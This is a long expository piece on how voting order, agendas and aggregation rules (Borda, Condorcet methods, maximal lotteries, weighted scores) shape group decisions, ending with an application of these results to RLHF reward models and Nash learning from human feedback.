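A constraint that fails the test doesn't always make the result depend on the voting order. The board can check by first taking a straw vote on every question. If the majority answers are compatible and nobody changes their mind, every order will give the same result.

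In *Unanimity Overruled*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) show which bundles an agenda setter can get by choosing the voting order when the majority answers conflict. The setter can get a bundle exactly when it is possible and no other possible bundle keeps all its majority answers and adds another. For instance, if majorities support five projects and the budget covers any three but no more, the setter can get any of the ten combinations of three.

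The same reasoning applies to dividing a sum of money. Suppose three members want to divide 10 million among departments A, B and C as 5–4–1, 1–5–4 and 4–1–5. For each department, a majority supports at least 4 million, which makes 12 million in total. If the members settle A's share first and then B's, C gets only 2 million. The setter can put the shortfall on any one department or spread it among them.

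### When the order can overrule everyone

The government raised taxes although all three members opposed it, but neither the court nor the board with three projects can overrule a unanimous answer in this way. Nehring and colleagues prove that some voting order can overrule a unanimous answer, for some set of views, if and only if some minimal incompatible set contains at least four propositions.

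If the largest minimal incompatible set has three propositions, two earlier majority decisions are enough to overrule an answer. At least one person belongs to both majorities and must therefore also accept the result. In the court, for example, judge 1 accepts both p and q and so agrees that the defendant is liable. If the set has four propositions, it can take three majorities to overrule an answer, and no one need belong to all three.

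List and Pettit describe three workers in a worker-owned company who are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each claim has a 2 to 1 majority, so if the group votes on the claims first, it will have to give up the pay rise.

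An organiser who knows which answers are unanimous can avoid this by putting those questions first. These unanimous answers must be compatible, since every member holds all of them. Later decisions can't reverse them. In the government example, voting on taxes first would have been enough.

### A majority cycle as a set of incompatible answers

The majority cycle in the previous section is another case of the same problem. A majority answered yes to each of three questions, "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The voters' answers follow the same pattern as the board members' plans for the three projects, but the constraint is transitivity instead of a budget. No ranking allows all three yes answers, but any two are compatible, so the three form a minimal incompatible set.

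If the group takes the questions in turn and gives priority to its earlier answers, it answers yes to the first two and has to answer no to the last. The resulting ranking is ABC if "C over A" comes last, BCA if "A over B" comes last, and CAB if "B over C" comes last.

In the first section, a reader of the board's minutes would have used transitivity in the same way to infer the board's preference between the two options it never compared in a vote.

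With four alternatives, a cycle can contain four answers, so the voting order can lead the group to reject a unanimous preference. Nehring and colleagues use three voters with the rankings ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. If the group first votes on "D over A", "A over B" and "B over C", each passes by 2 to 1. Transitivity then forces the group to rank D above C, although all three voters prefer C to D. This can't happen with only three alternatives, because no minimal incompatible set then has more than three members.

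For decisions about rankings, Nehring and colleagues show how to choose an order of questions that always respects unanimous preferences. They also show that for some other kinds of decision, no order fixed in advance can guarantee this.

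## Choosing a rule that depends less on order

A well-chosen order of questions can protect unanimous preferences in some decisions, but the order may still determine the outcome where members disagree. A group can go further by switching to one of several voting rules that reduce the effect of order, though each has a drawback that may be worse than the original problem.

### A test for path independence

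Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied conditions that make a group's choice the same whatever route it takes. Suppose a group splits its alternatives into two parts, chooses from each part, and then chooses between the winners. Its rule is *path-independent* if the result is always the same as choosing from the whole list at once. If C(S) stands for the alternatives chosen from a set S, including any that tie, then for all sets S and T,

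C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

Majority voting fails this test when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the group starts with the pairs {A, B} and {B, C}, the winners are A and B, and A wins the final vote. If it starts with {A, C} and {B, C}, the winners are C and B, and B wins.

A rule that never allows ties can give the same result in every voting order only if its choices between pairs of options form a ranking. Suppose it chooses A over B and B over C. If the group votes on B and C first, B wins and then loses to A. If the group votes on A and B first, A wins and then faces C. A must win that vote too, or the two orders would produce different results.

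### Arrow's theorem and the oligarchs

Which voting methods always produce a ranking? The American economist Kenneth Arrow answered this in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states his result with five conditions:

- The method works for any rankings that the voters might have.
- It always produces a ranking of the alternatives, possibly with ties.
- If every voter prefers one alternative to another, so does the group.
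- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always become the group's.
- The group's preference between two alternatives depends only on how voters rank those two. This condition is known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

With three or more alternatives, no method meets all five conditions. Two-way majority voting meets all but the second. Arrow later defended that condition by arguing that a ranking makes the group's choice independent of the path the group takes to reach it.

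Path independence requires slightly less than a full ranking if the rule allows ties. Suppose one member ranks three alternatives ABC, another ranks them CAB, and one alternative beats another only if both members prefer it. A beats B, while C ties with both. This isn't a ranking, because two alternatives that tie with C should also tie with each other. Yet the group ends up with A and C whatever order it compares the alternatives in, as long as it carries ties forward.

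Frederic Schick proposed escaping Arrow's theorem by dropping the requirement that ties be transitive. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, proves that doing so while keeping Arrow's other conditions leads to a "liberum veto oligarchy". A fixed set of people gets its way whenever its members agree, and any disagreement among them produces a tie. Each member can therefore prevent the group from preferring what that member opposes.

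The reason is that the voters shared by any two decisive sets also form a decisive set. A set of voters is *decisive* if the group prefers one alternative to another whenever everyone in the set does. Take any two decisive sets, and suppose that people in both rank ABC, people only in the first rank CAB, people only in the second rank BCA, and everyone else ranks CBA. The first set makes the group prefer A to B, and the second makes it prefer B to C. The group must then prefer A to C for its strict preferences to be transitive. But only the people in both sets prefer A to C, so by independence they can impose that preference against everyone else. A similar argument shows that they can do the same for every other pair of alternatives.

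The overlap of any two decisive sets is therefore decisive, and taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a smallest decisive set, the oligarchy. Majority rule can't meet the conditions because, with three voters, any two would be decisive, but the three possible pairs have no voter in common. Arrow's requirement of a full ranking reduces the oligarchy to one person.

The broadest oligarchy includes every voter and amounts to a unanimity rule. It leaves A, B and C tied when three voters rank them ABC, BCA and CAB. The group then has to break that tie, and if the chair breaks ties one vote at a time, the voting order can matter again.

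### Adding up fixed scores

A group can pass Plott's test by collecting more than rankings. Suppose the same three voters score each alternative from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 13 |

B wins whatever order the group votes in, because the alternative with the highest total overall also has the highest total in any smaller set that includes it. This works only if the scores stay fixed. If members gave new scores before each two-way vote, with 10 for the alternative they preferred and 0 for the other, every vote would be an ordinary majority vote and the cycle would return. An organiser should collect all the scores once, before the group eliminates anything.

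Adding scores also assumes that one person's points mean the same as another's. If voter 3 used scores of 8, 0 and 20 to express the same preferences, C would win with 23 points. A common scale prevents that change, but two people who write 10 still may not care equally. Arrow thought it made no sense to add different people's utilities. Amartya Sen later proved that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid an impossibility result unless those strengths can be compared across people.

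The voters must also report their scores honestly. If voter 1 lowers B's score from 6 to 0, B's total falls to 10 and voter 1's favourite, A, wins. Even when scores are honest, a Condorcet winner can lose. If two voters give A 6 and B 5 while a third gives A 0 and B 10, B wins by 20 points to 12 although two of the three prefer A.

Using the median score limits the effect of extreme scores. In the table, the medians are 4 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C, so B still wins, and voter 3 couldn't help C by giving it 100. But voter 1 could make A win by lowering B's score to 0. Median grading needs only grades such as "good" and "poor", and it satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions that apply to grades instead of rankings. However, voters must understand the grades in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if their standards for awarding "good" may differ widely, the grades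 contain no more usable information than rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

### When a losing alternative changes the winner

The Borda count also adds points, but it bases them on each alternative's position on each ballot. With three alternatives, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none.

Suppose three voters rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA. In a Borda count that gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. If the group first compares only B and C, B wins unanimously but then loses to A by 3 to 2, because a Borda count between two options is just a majority vote. A wins whichever pair the group compares first, so the result here depends only on whether the group votes in steps or on all three options at once.

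*Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (Gibbard 2014) traces Arrow's result chiefly to two requirements, and the example shows how they conflict. *Independence* means that preferences about unavailable alternatives don't affect the choice. *Fixity* means that a single group preference determines every choice, whatever alternatives are on the list. Recounting the Borda scores for each shortlist satisfies independence but not fixity, because the group preference can change with the list. Counting them once for the full list, and keeping those totals after C drops out, satisfies fixity, but preferences about C can still affect the choice.

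Keeping the original totals makes the choice path-independent, but whoever writes the full list can still influence the result. A wins if the list contains only A and B, but B wins if C is added, even though nobody prefers C to B. B's supporters therefore have a reason to nominate C.

*Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation* (Vannucci, 2022) distinguishes control over which options are on an agenda from control over how the group works through them. Producing a group ranking makes control over the process harmless, but not control over which options are included. Vannucci studies two ways for members to set the agenda themselves. In one, they propose an agenda and rank all admissible options at the same time. In the other, they settle the agenda first and then rank only the options on it.

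The simultaneous procedure allows many rules that treat all voters alike and resist both manipulation of the list and false rankings. Vannucci assumes here that members have single-peaked preferences over the possible group rankings, with their own ranking at the peak. These rules sometimes declare two options tied even when everyone prefers the same one. Under the second procedure, if Arrow's independence condition is imposed to protect the list, along with some minimal requirements of responsiveness to voters, the only rule left is one that always declares every option tied. An organiser worried about manipulation of the shortlist therefore has a reason to collect rankings of every admissible option before anyone knows which will stay on it, although members will then spend time ranking options that never come up.

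### Ranking everything at once

*Condorcet methods* elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and use a fixed formula if there isn't. Each member submits one full ranking, so there is no sequence of votes to manipulate.

One such method is ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. It takes the two-way results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the Oakland school board race, it accepts Resnick's win over Manigo by 557 votes and Hutchinson's over Resnick by 299. It then drops Manigo's 46-vote win over Hutchinson, so Hutchinson wins. This resembles the previous section's procedure for keeping answers compatible, except that the margins, rather than a chair, set the order.

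These methods aren't path-independent if a group applies them to parts of the list. If Resnick had withdrawn and the ballots had otherwise stayed the same, Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson. No Condorcet method can avoid this in a three-way cycle, because whoever wins would lose a two-way contest to one of the others. A chair who uses a Condorcet method to shorten the list, and then again to choose from what remains, can bring back the effect of order.

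Condorcet methods can also give a person a worse result for voting than for staying at home. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method that always elects one winner has this flaw when there are four or more alternatives and enough voters.

For linked issues, the equivalent remedy is to have voters rank whole bundles, which is practical only when there are few of them. Ten yes-or-no issues produce 1,024 bundles, more than anyone could realistically rank, even though a computer could easily count the 523,776 comparisons between pairs of bundles.

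If the ten issues fall into two clusters of three issues and two clusters of two, with no links between clusters, members need to rank only 24 bundles in total, split across four ballots. Leaving out impossible bundles shortens the list further and guarantees that the group can carry out the result. For example, a board that can afford only two of three projects would rank seven bundles instead of eight. A shortlist chosen by the chair is even shorter, but it lets the chair control which compromises the members can consider.

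### Requiring more than a majority

Cycles can't occur among m alternatives if one beats another only when more than (m − 1)/m of the voters prefer it. The same threshold prevents strong path dependence with m connected questions. A cycle contains at most m wins, and each voter must disagree with at least one of them, so the wins can't all exceed the threshold. A board of nine would need seven votes with four alternatives, and unanimity with ten.

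Voting order can matter even under a rule that prevents cycles. Suppose a board of five needs four votes to replace its current policy. All five members prefer both A and B to that policy, and three prefer A to B, so A is the Condorcet winner. If A comes up first, it passes unanimously, and B can't replace it. If B comes up first, it passes unanimously, and A then fails with three votes. The order matters because the first proposal to pass becomes the new status quo, and the other then needs four votes to replace it.

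A lower threshold may be enough if preferences have some structure. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in 1988 that when voters have Euclidean preferences and their ideal points form a single broad cluster, no policy can win 64 per cent of the votes against the average ideal point. This holds for any number of dimensions. A council split into two hostile camps wouldn't meet the condition. A 64 per cent rule also still lets 36 per cent of the members keep a policy that most people want to replace.

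### Leaving the order or the result to chance

Drawing the voting order by lot prevents the agenda setter from choosing it, but the result still depends on the order drawn. On the earlier board with the rankings ABDC, BDCA and CABD, sincere voters would still choose D in one of the twelve amendment orders, although everyone prefers B to D. The draw should take place after nominations close, so that nobody can add a proposal to suit the order.

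A *maximal lottery* picks directly among the alternatives at random. Its probabilities are set so that no single alternative or other lottery beats the lottery in expected majority margin. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins for certain. If everyone prefers one alternative to another, the second has no chance. For this board, A, B and C each have a probability of one third, and D has zero.

In a three-way cycle, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the Oakland candidates, this gives the following probabilities.

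| Candidate | Margin between the other two | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | 557 | 61.8% |
| Manigo | 299 | 33.1% |
| Resnick | 46 | 5.1% |

We can check these numbers by comparing the lottery with Hutchinson. Manigo beats Hutchinson by 46 votes and has a 33.1 per cent chance, while Resnick loses to Hutchinson by 299 and has a 5.1 per cent chance. Multiplying each margin by the candidate's chance gives about 15 votes in both cases, so the gain and loss cancel and the lottery's expected margin against Hutchinson is zero. Its expected margin against each of the other two candidates is also zero.

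Many people will object to choosing a school board member, or a budget, partly by chance. In a cycle, some majority will also prefer another alternative to the one the lottery selects, so there will be pressure to vote again. A group that adopts this method has to agree beforehand that the draw is final, and has to run it in a way that everyone can verify.

### Fixing the rules of order

Many legislatures limit the setter's choice with standing rules. In 1979, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle showed how such rules can create a stable result even when every policy can lose to another. If proposals may change only one dimension at a time, and preferences on each dimension are single-peaked and don't depend on the others, no permitted proposal can defeat the policy that takes the median position on every dimension. Shepsle called this kind of stable result a *structure-induced equilibrium*.

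The three voters with ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) could be deciding how much extra to spend on schools and on roads. The median is 0 for both, so separate votes lead to (0, 0) whichever comes first. Voters 2 and 3 would both prefer (2, 2), which is 2.83 units from their ideal points, while (0, 0) is 4 units away, but the rules don't allow proposals that change both budgets at once.

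The outcome also depends on how the rules divide the decision. Suppose the council votes on the total extra spending and then on the difference between schools and roads. The voters' favourite totals are 0, 4 and 4, and their favourite differences are 0, 4 and −4. The medians are a total of 4 and a difference of 0, so the same voters now reach a different equilibrium, (2, 2). William Riker objected in 1980 that people choose their institutions too, so members who keep losing will try to change the rules.

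Other standing rules fix the order of whole proposals, and Horan describes two common approaches. Parliaments in the English-speaking tradition tend to use formal precedence, as the US Congress does when two amendments conflict. Many parliaments in continental Europe and Latin America vote on the most extreme proposals first, which requires judging what each one contains.

Andreas Kleiner and Benny Moldovanu gave a reason for the second approach in 2017. When preferences are single-peaked, an agenda that works from the extremes towards the middle makes it safe to vote sincerely without knowing what the others want. Under simple majority rule, the Condorcet winner then wins.

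Suppose two members want a high budget, two want a low one, and one wants a medium budget, with high as second choice. Everyone else's second choice is medium, which is the Condorcet winner. If a successive agenda starts with medium and members accept only their favourite, medium fails 4 to 1 and high then wins. If the agenda starts with high and then low, both fail and medium wins. The member who wants medium can safely reject high, because that vote is decisive only if exactly two others want high, and those two will then help medium defeat low.

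The Swiss parliament also orders proposals by content, but it starts with the two that differ least. If the medium budget is closer to the high one than to the low one, members first choose between medium and high, then between the winner and low. Members who want a low budget may vote for high over medium in the first round, hoping that low will beat high more easily, so this order doesn't offer the same protection against strategic voting.

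Rules based on content work best when members agree on a scale for arranging the proposals. If they don't, whoever classifies a proposal as extreme has some of the power that the rule was supposed to remove. As Horan notes, no agenda with more than two alternatives treats them all alike, so even a fixed order favors whatever usually occupies a particular place.

### False reports

Voters can sometimes gain by voting strategically even when all the ballots are handed in at once. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved this for any rule that lets voters rank the alternatives in any order, always picks a single winner without using chance, allows at least three alternatives to win, and has no dictator, meaning a voter who always decides the outcome. Under any such rule, there is some combination of voters' preferences that gives at least one voter an incentive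 to misreport theirs. Gibbard's version also covers rules that use scores or grades.

The Borda count is especially easy to manipulate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four candidates ABCD, BACD and BACD. A candidate gets four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each last. B beats A by 11 points to 10, but if the first voter moves B to last place, B falls to 9 and A wins. When critics raised this problem, Borda reportedly replied that his method was for honest people. Two much earlier advocates of the method, Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, wanted voters to swear an oath before voting.

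The theorem doesn't show how often such opportunities arise or whether voters know enough to use them. It also has exceptions. With single-peaked preferences, electing the median voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice also gives nobody a reason to lie, but a candidate whom 99 per cent of voters dislike could then win one time in a hundred.

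### Protection from the chair and pressure from outside

Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, identify another possible drawback of making the order irrelevant. They study a committee that repeatedly chooses a policy and learns about each policy by trying it. Members vote strategically at each step. The committee is *agenda-independent* if no change of agenda can alter its choice, whatever its members have learned so far. Under majority rule, this means there must always be a Condorcet winner.

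Suppose a lobby wants policy X and can force the committee to adopt it only in the first of three periods. Without interference, the committee would choose Y, then X, then X. Forcing X early changes what the members learn first, so it may backfire. The committee may then choose two other policies, Z and W, in the remaining periods, leaving the lobby with one period of X instead of two.

Agenda-independence rules this out. Y was the Condorcet winner at the start, and trying X teaches the members nothing about the other policies, so Y still beats every policy except possibly X. The committee must therefore choose X or Y in the second period. If it chooses X, the lobby has two periods of X. If it chooses Y, the members have tried X and Y once each, as they would have without the lobby, and they choose X in the third period.

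Anesi and Yu prove the same result for uncertain learning and any number of periods. Under agenda-independence, pushing a policy never reduces the expected number of times the committee adopts it, and at some point increases it. They also construct a three-member committee that is open to agenda manipulation. If a lobby forces its policy through in the first period, this committee never adopts it again, whereas without the lobby it would have adopted the policy in every period after the first.

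The theorem uses "capture" narrowly, to describe whether outside pressure can backfire through what a committee learns. It doesn't imply that an agenda-independent committee is easier to bribe or persuade. In a single decision with no later choices, a lobby gains by getting its policy adopted under any rule. An agenda that a chair can manipulate doesn't reliably protect a committee from lobbies either, because the pressure may not backfire. The result gives a committee that repeatedly tries out policies a reason to guard against outside pressure, but it's a weak argument for keeping an agenda that the chair can exploit.

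The proof relies only on the fact that changing the members' opinion of X can't change which of the other policies they would choose. This also holds for fixed scores if learning about a policy changes only that policy's scores. So the concern also applies to some path-independent rules that don't use a sequence of majority votes.

### Matching a remedy to the problem

The best remedy depends on why the voting order affects the outcome. The table lists the main possibilities for readers who have done the checks in the earlier sections.

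| Source of order dependence | Possible remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority cycle | One Condorcet count over the full list | Members must rank everything, and a losing alternative can affect the winner |
| Majority cycle | Fixed scores, collected once | Points must be comparable and honest |
| Majority cycle | Maximal lottery | Chance decides the result |
| Majority cycle | Threshold above (m − 1)/m | A small minority can keep the status quo, and the first proposal to pass gains protection |
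| Setter who chooses the order | Random order | The result still depends on the draw |
| Setter who chooses the order | Fixed rule of order | Some places on the agenda keep an advantage |
| Strategic or badly informed voters on a single-peaked issue | Agenda from the extremes to the middle | Members must agree on the line |
| Setter who adds or withdraws alternatives | Rankings of all admissible options before the list is final | Longer ballots and possible ties |
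| Setter who writes new proposals between votes | Changes to only one dimension at a time | Popular compromises across dimensions never reach a vote |
| Linked issues | One vote on whole bundles, or on each linked cluster | The number of bundles doubles with every yes-or-no issue |
| Incompatible propositions | A ballot that lists only possible bundles | The group may reject a proposition that a majority supports |

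## Combining many people's values or several objectives in an AI system

The remedies in the previous section are for groups that know they are voting. Developers of AI systems also have to combine many people's judgments, or several objectives, into one choice, and they may adopt a voting rule without noticing. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a common way of training chatbots amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

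Which of the earlier results apply depends on what the system does with its options.

| What the system does | What carries over |
|---|---|
| Compares options two at a time and drops the loser | The results on agendas: if there is a cycle, the order can decide the winner |
| Gives every option one fixed score | Path independence: the order of comparisons doesn't matter, but the scores do |
| Fits scores to people's comparisons | The results on the Borda count: the winner can depend on which options people compare |
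| Adopts principles one at a time | The results on incompatible propositions |

The results on strategic voting mostly don't apply here. They assume that voters know the agenda and one another's preferences, but people paid to compare chatbot responses usually know neither.

Social choice theory also tends to start from a fixed list of alternatives. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) identifies differences between social choice and RLHF that affect how social choice theorems apply to AI training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) stresses two differences. First, a chatbot can write a practically unlimited number of responses, and people compare only a few of them. Second, the trained system's behavior is what finally matters, and it may differ from the result of combining people's judgments.

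### Objectives as voters

A majority cycle doesn't require several people. Suppose a developer scores three responses to the same question from 0 to 10 on three objectives.

| | Helpful | Honest | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Suppose an AI system chooses among three responses by comparing two at a time and keeping the one that is better on most objectives. Response A is more helpful and more harmless than B, B is more helpful and more honest than C, and C is more honest and more harmless than A. This procedure is equivalent to an amendment agenda with three sincere voters, one for each objective, so whichever response enters last wins.

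Kenneth May, who proved the theorem on majority rule between two alternatives, tested whether people choose this way. In 1954 he published an experiment in which 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Each partner ranked first on a different criterion (intelligence, looks or wealth), second on another and last on the third. Seventeen of the students chose in a cycle.

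The number of cycles alone proves little, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles, and 62 students tossing coins would have produced about 15 or 16 of them. But about half of those would have run in each direction, whereas all 17 of May's ran in the direction that comes from picking the partner who is better on two of the three criteria. The other 45 students gave consistent rankings, so most of them either cared more about one criterion or weighed the differences in some other way.

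### What a weighted sum settles

The usual way to avoid such a cycle is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Each response then has one fixed total, so the order in which responses are compared doesn't matter. If all the weights are positive, a response that is worse than another on every objective can't win.

Unequal weights are easier to defend for objectives than for people, though the weights still decide the outcome. A group that gives one member twice the weight of another has to explain why, but nobody is obliged to weight helpfulness and honesty equally.

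| Weights for helpful, honest, harmless | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 17 | 16 | B |
| 2, 1, 1 | 25 | 23 | 17 | A |
| 1, 1, 2 | 21 | 19 | 25 | C |

Whoever chooses the weights therefore has as much power here as whoever chooses the order of votes in a three-way cycle. The choice of units can also change the result. If the team measuring harmlessness moves from a 10-point to a 20-point scale and nobody adjusts the weights, the winner changes from B to C.

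Some responses can't win under a weighted average of scores, whatever the weights. Suppose one response scores 10 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always averages 4, and at least one of the other two averages 5 or more. A developer who wants the compromise needs a different rule, such as choosing the response whose lowest score is highest.

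### Training on human comparisons

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rarely score responses by hand. Many use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people say which of two they prefer.
2. The developers fit a *reward model*, a program that predicts those choices by giving each response a number, its reward.
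3. They train the language model to write responses with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before.

The standard way to fit the rewards is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, it predicts that the share of people who prefer A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal rewards predict an even split, and the larger A's lead, the closer the prediction gets to 100 per cent.

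If response A has a higher reward than B, and B has a higher reward than C, then A has a higher reward than C, even if a majority prefers C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, when there are no ties, some set of rewards agrees with every majority if and only if the majority relation has no cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities rank the responses, and any rewards that decrease from the top of the ranking to the bottom agree with them. A developer only has to check groups of three responses, because without ties any longer cycle contains a three-way one.

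Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits the simplest preference cycle. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To predict a 2 to 1 split, the model must give the preferred option a reward that is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would then add up to about 2.08. But they must add up to zero, because each option's reward is added once and subtracted once.

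The Bradley–Terry fit therefore has to compromise. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that, under ideal conditions, it ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score here is the average share of people who prefer it to a response drawn at random from the pool that supplies the comparisons. The proof assumes that the developers know the true split of opinion on every pair, and that the reward model can give each response any number, independently of the others.

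The proof relies on the fact that, at the best fit, changing one response's reward slightly can't reduce the total error. For the Bradley–Terry error, this is true only if the response's average predicted share of support against the pool equals its average actual share, which is its Borda score. Raising a response's reward always raises its predicted share, so of two responses, the one with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

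Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. They say the rule favours breadth of acceptability. A response that does fairly well against everything can outrank one that a narrow majority prefers to every rival, and critics of the Borda count say this rewards blandness.

### How the choice of comparisons picks the winner

The score is an average over the pool, so it depends on how often each response appears there. In the three-way cycle with majorities of two thirds, a pool with equal shares of each response gives all three a score of 0.5. For example, A scores 2/3 against B, 1/3 against C and 1/2 against itself.

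Now suppose half the pool is A, a quarter is B and a quarter is C. C's score is

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.542.

The same calculation gives the other scores below.

| Share of A, B and C in the pool | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Tie |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.542 | C |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.542 | 0.500 | 0.458 | A |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.458 | 0.542 | 0.500 | B |

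(Comparing a response with itself counts as a tie. Leaving such comparisons out doesn't change the fit, since equal rewards already predict an even split.)

People's preferences are the same in every row, and the winner is the response that beats the most common one. Choosing which responses people compare therefore works like setting an agenda. Anyone who controlled the pool and knew which response the majority preferred in each pair could make any of the three win. Even if the pool is evenly split, one response is likely to come out slightly ahead, because training involves chance. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue that the model would then lean towards that response although it is no better than the others. They also give a case without a cycle in which adding a third response to the pool makes the majority's favourite lose,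 as can happen under the Borda count.

The rewards in the second row of the table are close together. If we set A's reward at zero, C's is about 0.17 and B's about −0.17, so the reward model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer C to B, although two thirds actually prefer B. The last step of training can turn C's small lead into a large one. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to its probability before this step times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is larger when the penalty for changing is weaker. If the model originally gave A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, and β is 20, it will give C about 93 per cent of the time after training.

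The pool can become uneven even if the developer doesn't intend it, because the candidates usually come from a language model, which may write the same answer in many slightly different ways. If the pool contains two wordings of A and one each of B and C, A makes up half of it. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that standard Bradley–Terry fitting isn't robust to such near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues also propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. In this example, the tie would return if the two wordings of A shared a third of the weight. This remedy depends on how someone chooses to measure the similarity between responses.

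### When the reward model has to generalise

Real reward models calculate rewards from a limited set of features, so they can't set each response's reward independently. The guarantees of the Borda count may then fail. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features can't always reproduce the Borda ranking. Such a reward can even rank a response above one that everyone prefers to it.

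In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study this problem with principles as the voters. Some developers have people or AI systems compare responses according to written principles, such as being helpful, honest and harmless. A reward model trained on these comparisons could prefer a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than the alternative.

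A reward model can reverse part of a ranking even when it is fitted to a single principle. For example, a principle ranks three responses with A first, then C, then B. In the features that the reward model uses, A is far from the other two, while B and C are almost identical. There is also a limit on how strongly the reward can respond to the features. The two comparisons that involve A dominate the fit, and the formula that best separates A from the others puts B slightly above C. When several principles disagree, this reversal can occur without an explicit limit, because the disagreements keep the rewards from spreading far apart.

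A more complicated formula doesn't guarantee that the fit will respect unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still fail to do so with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with small neural networks of any fixed width above one if their parameters have suitable limits. They also prove that, in an idealised setting, the fit does respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons all have the same length and point equally in all directions in feature space. The choice of which pairs to compare can therefore repair a reward model as well as distort it. Even with this repair, the fitted ranking can contradict a majority ranking that has no cycle.

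More detailed features can also add error when people disagree. A reward model whose features don't distinguish A from C has to predict an even split between them, although two thirds of people prefer C. If the features distinguish all three responses, the model has to fit the whole cycle, which no set of rewards can do. Dong and colleagues prove that the error of any reward model divides into two parts, one from distinctions it misses and one from majority preferences that no set of numbers can match. In their experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

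### Nash learning from human feedback

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced *Nash learning from human feedback*, which replaces the single score for each response with a model that predicts what share of people prefer one response to another. This model can represent a cycle. The developers then train a language model so that its responses do as well as possible in these comparisons against its strongest possible opponent. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty for departing from the original model, the result is a maximal lottery over responses, the kind of random choice that the previous section applied to the Oakland candidates.

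In the cycle with majorities of two thirds, the lottery gives each response a probability of one third, however often each appears in the pool. If the pool contains two identical copies of A, they share A's one-third probability. *Statistical Impossibility* proves that, without ties, the trained model varies its answer exactly when no Condorcet winner exists, in which case it uses at least three responses.

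A chatbot answers the same kind of question many times, so the lottery's probabilities become shares of its answers. This is an advantage over using the lottery in a school board election, where there is only one draw and supporters of the other candidates get nothing. But people may reasonably want one consistent answer to some questions, such as what counts as a dangerous request.

Halpern and colleagues also report a guarantee by Gölz and colleagues about how much value a method can lose. Suppose each person gives each response a value from 0 to 1, and the probability that they pick one response over another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number η. The larger η is, the more reliably people pick the response they value more. *Distortion* is the highest average value that any way of choosing could achieve, divided by the average value the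 method achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. For large η, Nash learning has a distortion of at most about η/2, and no method that sees one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee less. Reward learning without a penalty has a distortion of at least about η, and possibly as much as a multiple of η². These figures compare worst cases, so they don't show which method does better on ordinary data.

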